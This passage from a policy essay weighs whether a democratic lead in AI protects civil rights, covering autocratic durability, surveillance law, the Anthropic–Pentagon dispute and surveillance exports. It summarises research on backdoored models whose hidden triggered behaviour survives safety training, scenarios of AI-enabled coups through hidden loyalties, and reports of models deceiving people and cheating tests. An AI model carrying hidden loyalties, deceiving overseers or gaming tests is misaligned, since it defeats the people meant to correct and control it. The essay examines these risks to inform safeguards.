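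| Threats that AI removes | Chance of ending each year | Years until the regime has an even chance of having ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 34 |
| Popular uprisings | 1.8% | 38 |
| Uprisings and coups | 0.44% | 159 |

A regime would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if its yearly risk of losing power fell to 0.07%. The 2% figure is invented, and Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, some of which outlived their leaders. Still, the table shows that ending the threat of popular uprisings makes a ruler only slightly safer, and that lock-in requires him to be safe from his own colleagues.

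With AI, an authoritarian ruler would depend less on generals and more on the people who train the models, run the datacentres and hold the passwords. He would have fewer people to watch, but a technician who gained control of an obedient robot army could stage a coup alone, without the thousands of soldiers a general has to persuade.

The ruler also can't easily check whether the machines are loyal. Aschenbrenner assumes that a leader could program them to be perfectly obedient. Amodei writes that training AI is more like growing something than building it, and that models have deceived people and cheated in tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers gave models a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove it. A security chief might plant a secret loyalty to himself in the same way. The ruler could have a second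 AI inspect the first, but he would then have to trust the people who built the second.

Succession would remain difficult even if the AI were loyal to the ruler. If he names an heir whom the AI will obey, the heir has a reason to remove him early. If he names nobody, his colleagues have to fight for control of the AI when he dies. He could tell the AI to carry out his wishes for ever, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument allows, but this would work only if his colleagues accepted the AI's rule after his death or were too weak to resist it.

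Outside pressure is the one threat to authoritarian rulers that a democratic lead in AI could directly preserve. Caplan argues that while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which tends to demoralise them. Military pressure is less promising. If an American lead in AI can't overcome China's nuclear deterrent, it can't remove a Chinese dictatorship that has become permanent at home.

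### Whether AI informs rulers or misleads them

Planned economies performed badly in the twentieth century partly because no central office could collect and use what millions of people knew. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could make centralization an advantage, because machine learning benefits from having all the data in one place. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the claim in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) and calls it usefully wrong.

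*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) explains why autocrats struggle to find out whether their policies are working. Democracies learn this, though imperfectly, from elections, courts and newspapers. Autocrats punish people who bring bad news, so they rely on numbers, which officials then manipulate. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city flats to improve the statistics, and the villagers became poor again.

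Machine learning can make such errors worse. If police train a model on arrest records, it will direct them to groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This happens in democracies too, but there the people affected can protest or go to court. Farrell and colleagues argue that in an autocracy the algorithm has the same biases as the officials, so nobody inside the system notices the errors.

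Most of their examples are about officials, though, and some could support Harari. China had an online system for reporting diseases before Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, but local authorities didn't use it properly and punished a doctor who raised the alarm. An AI that read hospital records directly might have warned Beijing sooner. Farrell and colleagues were also thinking of algorithms that pursue a single measurable target, whereas a language model can read a million complaints and report problems that nobody thought to measure.

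But AI can only read what people dare to write. *Spirals of Delusion* cites a 2013 study which speculated that China was slow to delete some online complaints because leaders learned from them what was going wrong. The leaked censorship examples suggest that such complaints may now disappear sooner. A ruler could still see them by keeping an uncensored copy for himself, but people who know that the state reads everything will write less.

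*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a cycle in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which leads to worse decisions and then to more repression. An AI adviser might interrupt this cycle, since it has no career or family to protect. But the officials who train it would risk their own careers and families by giving the leader a system that contradicts him.

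A regime can survive bad information. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. AI could help an autocracy last longer while making it worse at governing, in which case Amodei would be right about its durability and Farrell and colleagues about its mistakes.

### Evidence that would decide between these views

Researchers could use satellite data to test whether AI gives rulers better information. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), and found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. This exaggeration should shrink first in the Chinese prefectures that adopt AI monitoring first if Harari is right, but stay the same or grow if Farrell and colleagues are right. Researchers could identify the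 early adopters from procurement records like those Beraja and colleagues used.

A government that uses AI to find and fix grievances should face fewer protests of every size. If it only frightens people into silence, small protests should become rarer, but large ones should still take it by surprise. In November 2022, protests against the zero-Covid policy broke out in many Chinese cities despite a vast network of police cameras. The government dropped the policy within weeks, and police used phone data to trace participants. These protests fit the second pattern better, but they are only one episode, and surveillance may have shortened them.

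The number of police officers and censors is a better measure of how much a government depends on human enforcers than the number of cameras. If AI is replacing these people, their numbers should fall across the country without any loosening of control. Even then, the government might still need soldiers in an emergency. The clearest proof that rulers can do without human enforcers would be a government that stayed in power by using machines against a crowd after its own troops had refused to fire, and there is no known case of that.

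## Whether superiority protects rights inside the leading democracy

An elected government can buy the same surveillance software and armed drones as a dictator, so whether a democratic lead protects rights depends partly on what the leading country does at home. Advocates of a lead start from the fact that no rights survive conquest. The good constitutions of Norway and the Netherlands made no difference when Germany occupied both countries in 1940. Coercion can also restrict rights without an invasion. Finland stayed a democracy during the Cold War, but Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Finnish publisher declined to print *The Gulag Archipelago* for fear of offending Moscow.

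The argument is sound, but it shows only that rights require security from foreign powers. It doesn't show that security is enough to protect them, or that a country must be superior to be secure. Finland and Norway get almost perfect scores from Freedom House, although neither could defeat a great power. They rely on strong allies and on deterrence, which can work between equals.

Rights survive only if they escape both foreign domination and domestic threats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a long AI lead raises the chance of escaping foreign domination from 90% to 98%, but also brings secrecy and automated forces that cut the chance of rights surviving at home from 95% to 85%. The overall chance then falls from 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) to 83.3% (0.98 × 0.85). In this example, the lead improves the overall chance only if the chance at home stays above about 87%.

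### Rivalry and rights before AI

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell suggested that in any modern country living in constant fear of war, "specialists on violence" might take over from businessmen and politicians, control the news, and make everyone work for defence. He offered this as a possibility rather than a firm forecast, and the United States did not become such a state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this to Americans' hostility to high taxes, conscription and central planning. If Friedberg is right, domestic politics kept the defence effort from turning the country into a garrison state.

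The intelligence agencies came closer to Lasswell's picture. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the FBI had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and at one point had a list of 26,000 people to round up in an emergency. The CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The FBI had begun its secret campaign against domestic groups in 1956, when the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

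Surveillance after 2001 is an even better test, because the United States then had no military equal. After the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended it that year. Military superiority had not made Americans feel safe, and the fear caused by 19 hijackers was enough to lead the government to expand surveillance.

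Rivalry has also helped to extend rights. Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that American officials thought segregation helped Soviet propaganda, especially in newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. The Justice Department made this argument to the Supreme Court in its brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in schools. Dudziak doesn't claim that foreign policy alone brought desegregation, and she describes the limits of its influence. Concern for the country's image also led the government to revoke the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who criticised American racism abroad.

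Dudziak's evidence better supports the view that competition protects rights than the view that superiority does. Washington worried about opinion in Ghana and India because those countries could lean towards Moscow. If the United States were so far ahead in AI that it no longer needed other countries' goodwill, it would lose this reason to treat its own citizens better.

American democracy did correct many of these abuses, but slowly. The NSA collected telegrams for 28 years before Congress exposed the practice, and phone records for about 12 years before Edward Snowden leaked proof of it. If AI goes from useful to transformative in three or four years, a correction that takes a decade may come too late.

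### Governments that need their citizens

Wars have sometimes given ordinary people bargaining power. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income-tax rates far more than those that stayed out. They and Massimiliano Onorato then studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). Railways made huge armies possible, and precision weapons later made them less useful.

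These studies measure taxes and the size of armies, so the evidence for a connection with civil rights comes more from individual cases. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918. In March 1948 the American labour leader A. Philip Randolph told senators that he would urge Black men to refuse to serve in a segregated army, and in July President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces. But the Soviet Union conscripted millions without giving them rights, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war. Conscription seems to help people gain rights when they are already free to organise. Americans also kept their rights after the draft ended in 1973, perhaps because the government still needed workers and taxpayers.

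AI might end that need as well. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue in 2024. If AI did most of the work, a few companies might pay most of the tax, giving the government more reason to please them than to please voters.

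Norway is a counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil without becoming less democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Voters could also tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while they still have the power to do so. But a lead over China would not protect that power, and a race to automate the army would weaken it sooner.

### How a few people could seize power

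A small group could also take control quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make this easier.

- A head of government could openly make military and official AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the law. He would then need much less cooperation from soldiers and civil servants.
- A company executive, an official or a spy could train a hidden loyalty into a model that everyone else trusts. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and armed forces could deploy the result without knowing.
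- A few people could have exclusive access to the best models. They could use millions of copies to plan a takeover, find flaws in military networks and design weapons before anyone else had AI good enough to stop them.

All three reduce the number of people who have to know about a plot. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the plot has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of staying secret. With five people, the chance is 90%.

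Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reason from scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI. Today's models cannot replace an army or a civil service. Plotters would also have to hold buildings, keep the electricity on and persuade the public to accept them, and rival companies' models might help expose them. But the danger grows as the plotters' AI gets further ahead of everyone else's. If the US government put its best researchers into one secret project, it might increase its lead over China but also make the United States easier to take over from within.

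### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, tested who can limit the government's use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human supervision.

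In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security, or to compel it to provide Claude as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act.

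Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, which blocked these measures in March, notes that they would, for example, have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website and barred a company that used Claude for customer service from being a defence contractor.

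Hegseth also made formal designations under two procurement laws, which two courts reviewed separately and decided differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
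| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted on the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that relied heavily on the company's "hostile" statements to the press. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

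In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by a vote of two to one. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic deliberately changes how its product works when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers such manipulation even if the company has "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

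The government has a serious democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier can criticise the government or decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from suppliers its missions depend on. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is aligned with the Trump administration, but people who distrust that administration might also hesitate to let companies decide how an army fights. Amodei himself writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

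Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion upheld in September still applies.

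Michael had not softened his position by 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState, a conservative site, reports that the company had allowed it.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won in one court and carried on criticising the government. A Chinese company could hardly do the same, which reflects well on American institutions. But little protected Americans from the uses that Anthropic had prohibited. The restriction was a term in a private contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The U.S. District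 Court for the Northern District of California did not find that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, and neither court decided how much surveillance the law allows.

### What surveillance the law already allows

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects people from mass surveillance only if the law prohibits it, and American law leaves a large gap. The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's home or papers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment generally did not protect records people had given to a bank or phone company. The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and police now need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records.

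Government agencies have interpreted *Carpenter* as not applying to data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it had bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it does not cover most apps and data brokers. A weather app can therefore sell a user's location data to a broker, who can sell it to an agency that would have needed a warrant to demand the same information from the phone company. Two civil liberties groups describe how much data the Department of War and other agencies collect, and warn about what AI could do with it, in a brief supporting Anthropic (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

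Until recently, agencies lacked the staff to read most of the personal data they could buy. Spending ten minutes a day on each of 330 million Americans would take nearly seven million analysts working eight-hour days. If an AI model read 10,000 tokens a day about each person, at one dollar per million tokens, it would cost about $3.3 million a day. That is $1.2 billion a year, or around 1% of what the United States spends on intelligence. The model would make many mistakes, and buying the data would cost extra, but the shortage of readers would no longer protect anyone's privacy.

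In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before obtaining such data from brokers. The Senate never voted on it.

### The present state of American freedom

The latest ratings of American democracy, published in early 2026, cover 2025 and therefore leave out the dispute with Anthropic. Freedom House still rates the United States as Free but gave it 81 points out of 100, down from 84 a year earlier and 94 in 2010. The US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell more sharply, from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and V-Dem downgraded the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral one.

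Both organisations rely heavily on experts' judgments. Andrew Little and Anne Meng warned in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become gloomier, since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline. But a fall as large as the one V-Dem recorded is hard to attribute to gloom alone. There is no good evidence that AI caused it. The fall happened while the United States led the world in AI models, chips and investment, so a lead does not guarantee liberal government. The United States is still much freer than China, which Freedom House gives about nine points out of 100.

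### Legal safeguards

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes several laws to protect citizens from a government with powerful AI. The simplest would stop agencies from buying data in bulk to avoid needing a warrant. Congress could pass it without waiting for new technology. But this law would not cover the tax, benefit and immigration records the government already holds, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share more of their unclassified data with each other. A good law would also limit what agencies may do when they combine their own records.

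Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in law enforcement, while allowing them against foreign enemies. The ban would be simple enough that officers would know at once that an order to use the weapons at home was illegal. But drones built for use abroad could also be flown at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of the army for policing, but the Insurrection Act lets a president override it in some emergencies. A ban with a similar exception would fail in the situation that people fear most. Even without exceptions, it would still depend on someone being able to stop a leader who ignored it.

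For this reason, Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Choosing how many judges must agree is difficult. Suppose that three judges hold keys, that plotters have a 30% chance of intimidating or deceiving each judge, and that a foreign enemy has a 5% chance of stealing each key.

| Keys needed to switch the weapons off | Chance that plotters prevent a shutdown | Chance that the enemy can switch them off |
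|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 14% |
| Any two | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three | 66% | 0.01% |

A switch that protects citizens well is therefore dangerous in a war. The numbers are invented, and they assume that the three judges are compromised or robbed independently, which is optimistic if they work in the same building. Congress could reduce this tradeoff by requiring separate keys for weapons kept at home and those deployed abroad.

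Courts may also be too slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule, and the California court took more than two weeks to issue its first injunction. By comparison, the Soviet coup of 1991 was over in three days. It might be safer if authorization to use the weapons expired every few days unless a court renewed it, so that a delay would leave them switched off. Commanders would probably accept this for weapons at home but not at the front.

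Developers could also train the systems to refuse illegal orders, as both Amodei and Davidson et al. recommend. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this legally uncertain, because if training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, training a military model to refuse to help with a coup might count too. A court could distinguish the two cases because the department asked only for lawful uses, and the court would still need to find a risk to national security. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting restrictions that a supplier has disclosed and the law already requires. Even then, outside auditors would have to check the model for hidden loyalties that override its training.

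Finally, Amodei wants anyone who faces legal or regulatory action by the government to have AI at least as capable as the government's. This would help a small business in a tax dispute or a defendant who can't afford a good lawyer. It would also create customers for Anthropic. The government would still have an advantage, because it would have more data and could run more copies of its model. Equal AI also wouldn't help people who don't know that the government is watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. People would therefore also need a right to be told that they had been watched, at least after an investigation ends. Congress and the courts would need models as good as the president's, because most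 citizens can't inspect a secret programme.

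## Whether a leading democracy can protect rights in other countries

Americans who object to how their government uses AI can sue it or vote against it, but Ugandans and Emiratis can't. An American lead therefore protects them only if it changes how their own governments behave or stops a worse government from taking over. Anthropic expects the leading country's rules to spread with its technology, and says Chinese surveillance exports already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Research on earlier great powers and on the surveillance trade provides some evidence for judging these claims.

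### Power shifts and waves of regime change

Democracy, fascism and communism all spread in sudden waves during the twentieth century. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt changes in the ranking of the great powers set off these waves. He studies four shocks: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse.

A rising power can impose its system by force (coercion), as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It can also use trade, aid and patronage to make its system more rewarding to adopt (inducement), as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also copy whichever system seems to have won, even if the rising power does very little to promote it (emulation). For example, fascism gained admirers in the 1930s partly because Germany recovered from the Depression, which people blamed on the American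 system.

Gunitsky tests the argument statistically in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), using about 7,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1900 and 2000. The main outcome is the country's score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He relates this score to the yearly change in one great power's share of the total strength of the great powers, measured by an index of population, industry and military resources. He runs separate models for the United States, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and controls for income, growth, past regimes and democracy among a country's neighbours.

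The article's supplement, *Robustness Checks*, includes a version of the model that compares each country with itself over time. It estimates that when the United States gains ten percentage points of great-power strength over five years, democracy scores rise by an average of 0.23. The same gain lowers scores by 0.47 if the Soviet Union makes it and by 0.62 if Nazi Germany does. Gunitsky predicts these directions, but the effects are small. An average rise of 0.23 is equivalent to one country in 43 improving by ten points while the rest stay the same. The model may understate the effect because it also controls for the share of democracies in the world, which is part of the wave it is supposed to explain.

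In Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), reviewers of Gunitsky's book question which way the causation runs. Kyle Lascurettes notes that on Gunitsky's own index the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s and lost most of its strength between 1990 and 1992. Eastern Europe had already begun to abandon communism by then, so that change may have helped cause the Soviet decline. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms started the decline, but replies that it still affected other countries much as earlier declines had.

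Many countries that become democracies during a wave of democratization later return to authoritarian rule. Gunitsky compares these waves to stock-market bubbles because outside pressure produces democracies in places that lack the conditions to sustain them.

His theory concerns sudden victories and collapses, so it gives little support to hopes placed in a small, steady lead in AI. He says it won't apply if this century has no such crises. A runaway acceleration in AI might be one. Even then, what other countries copied would depend on what people there thought had succeeded. If AI made the United States rich while its civil liberties declined, other governments might copy the technology without adopting the liberties.

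### What a democracy does when it has a rival

Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, explains why a powerful democracy sometimes supports dictators. A democracy with no serious rival can safely let a friendly dictatorship fall, because the new government has no other great power to join. If there is a rival, a revolution in a poor and divided country could move that country to the rival's side, so the democracy prefers a reliable dictator.

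Boix tests this with data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. Richer countries are generally more democratic, so he estimates how much income raises democracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, under different international orders. The last column shows what his estimates imply for a country whose income per head rises from $1,000 to $12,000.

| International order | Years | Effect of income | Direct effect of the rise in income |
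|---|---|---|---|
| All great powers are democratic | 1918–32, 1991–2000 | 0.172 | +0.43 |
| Democratic and authoritarian powers form rival blocs | 1933–90 | 0.104 | +0.26 |
| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | +0.20 |
| Authoritarian powers dominate | Before 1849 | −0.027 | −0.07 |

Boix's summary gives a wider gap than these coefficients produce, 0.5 against 0.15. The periods also differed in many ways besides the balance of power, so the estimates can't isolate its effect with much confidence.

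As long as China remains a great power, the world will be divided into rival blocs, even if America has a long lead in AI. Boix finds that in such a world, rising income protected existing democracies from collapse almost as well as in a democratic order (0.055 against 0.060), but did less than half as much to produce new ones (0.043 against 0.096). During the Cold War, for example, American power helped keep West Germany free but did not free Poland. By analogy, an AI lead would do most for people who are already free and have a threatening neighbour, such as the 23 million in Taiwan.

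A leading democracy might do harm in other countries. During the Cold War the CIA helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and the United States supported dictators from Chile to Zaire. *Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) estimated that American and Soviet interventions each reduced democracy in the target country by about 33%. The published version, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), found a significant decline after American interventions to prop up a leader, and a similar but less certain one after Soviet interventions. The decline faded once the intervention ended. Superpowers don't choose their targets at random, so some of these countries might have become less democratic anyway, but the results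 provide no evidence that a democratic patron was better for them.

Foreign aid followed the same pattern. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found that aid to African countries had a small positive effect on democracy only after the Cold War, when donors could credibly threaten to withdraw it. Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) adds that autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change in that period. For example, Congress made part of Egypt's $1.3 billion in yearly military aid conditional on human rights, but in 2024 the Biden administration waived the conditions and paid in full.

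### The trade in surveillance technology

Chinese companies are the largest exporters of facial recognition. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists who studied the technology's effect on unrest in China, counted 201 Chinese deals to export it and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. The paper found no such pattern in American AI exports or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

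Purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyer's political institutions. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Chinese exports entrench autocrats, but a ruler who is already cracking down would both buy cameras and weaken the courts. The study doesn't show that the crackdown would have failed without the cameras. Individual cases provide more direct evidence. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials break into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, so that police could stop his planned rallies. Huawei denied it.

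Democracies both sell and buy AI surveillance systems. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found Chinese suppliers in 63 countries and American ones in 32. It also found that about half of advanced democracies were using some form of AI surveillance. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police and that Swedish cameras had gone into Chinese surveillance projects. In 2025 the Associated Press traced much of the design of China's police systems to American companies, including IBM. Some of these sales were old, and several companies said they had obeyed the law. The law often allowed such sales, which is part of the problem.

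A ban on American and European sales would therefore stop some abuses, but China, the largest exporter, could take over the customers. A better American AI model wouldn't displace Chinese cameras if the buyer wants to use them to watch the opposition.

### Chips in return for restraint

Amodei proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment with countries that reject AI-powered repression and deny them to adversaries. This is what Gunitsky calls inducement. Members of such a coalition would also need safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, such as bans on using autonomous weapons at home and on buying personal data in bulk. The United States has adopted neither ban, so it would have to change its laws to qualify.

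American officials already have some power to impose such conditions. In October 2019 the Commerce Department blacklisted Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies over abuses in Xinjiang, and a year later it began to consider human rights in nearly all export-licence decisions. In 2023 the United States and about two dozen other countries endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on exports that governments could use for repression. The 2025 executive order that promotes American AI exports requires sellers to obey export-control law, but it includes no condition on how the buying government treats its people.

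Enforcement would require an agreed definition of repression, inspectors who can find out what customers run on the chips, and a penalty severe enough to deter abuse. A government that cancels an export licence can stop future deliveries but can't recall chips already delivered, while an American cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. The threat to cut off supply is more credible than Cold War aid conditions were, because Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia abroad. That leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew, and it also depends on the US government's willingness to lose sales.

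### Rules in exported models

Companies can also attach rules to the models they sell. OpenAI's terms prohibit several kinds of surveillance. In October 2025 the company said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies that had asked ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media. OpenAI could ban them because they had to send their requests to its service. If a police force runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't see its requests or cut off its access.

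A company may not know what a customer is doing, even on the company's own servers. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere by then. A supplier can therefore refuse even an allied government, but refusing achieves little if a competitor accepts the business.

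Effective rules would need independent audits, common terms across the main suppliers and a ban on deliveries that the supplier can't monitor. Foreign governments would reasonably object that such monitoring lets an American company inspect their secrets. The rules would also have to protect foreigners, unlike the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, which covered only Americans.

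European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI inside the Union since February 2025, including social scoring and most scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to stop companies from exporting systems that the Act bans at home, but the final text doesn't include that restriction.

### A taboo on AI-enabled tyranny

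In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that the world might come to regard the worst uses of powerful AI, such as mass surveillance, as crimes against humanity. Such a taboo would work partly because governments would follow each other's example to avoid being seen as outcasts.

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but China kept its surveillance cameras. (The United States was not a member at the time.) The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding on countries that ratify it, but lets them exempt national security, the reason most governments give for surveillance.

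The taboo on chemical weapons has held fairly well, with terrible exceptions such as Syria. A treaty with inspectors supports it, and nerve gas leaves traces in soil and blood. The ban on torture is a closer comparison for protecting rights in other countries, because governments mostly torture people in their own custody and deny it. China ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988. In 2014 Amnesty said it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years.

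To enforce a taboo on AI repression, other governments would need evidence and the will to act on it. The evidence from Xinjiang was unusually good, yet in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even debating it. The International Criminal Court couldn't easily step in, because neither China nor the United States is a member.

### American datacentres in the Gulf monarchies

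The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the clearest test of whether the United States will ask for better protection of rights in return for chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help to run. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

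Conditions have worked there before. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties with China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Commerce Department also attached security and reporting requirements to the chips. These conditions protect American technology from China, but officials have announced none about surveillance of residents. Microsoft says its arrangement with G42 also includes assurances of "responsible" use, but the two governments haven't published the agreement.

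The omission matters because the Emirates have a record of repressing activists. Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human-rights activist, has been in prison since 2017, and a court gave him another 15 years in 2024. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the Emirati government hack activists and journalists, and three of them later paid $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges.

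A condition against surveillance would be hard to check by counting chips, because surveillance could use so few of them. The Emirates have about 11 million residents. An AI model that read 10,000 tokens a day about each of them would process 110 billion tokens a day. If one chip handles 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day, about 255 chips could do all the reading, which is 0.7% of G42's 35,000. Inspectors would have to examine the software and the customers, and the government could still run the system on older chips elsewhere.

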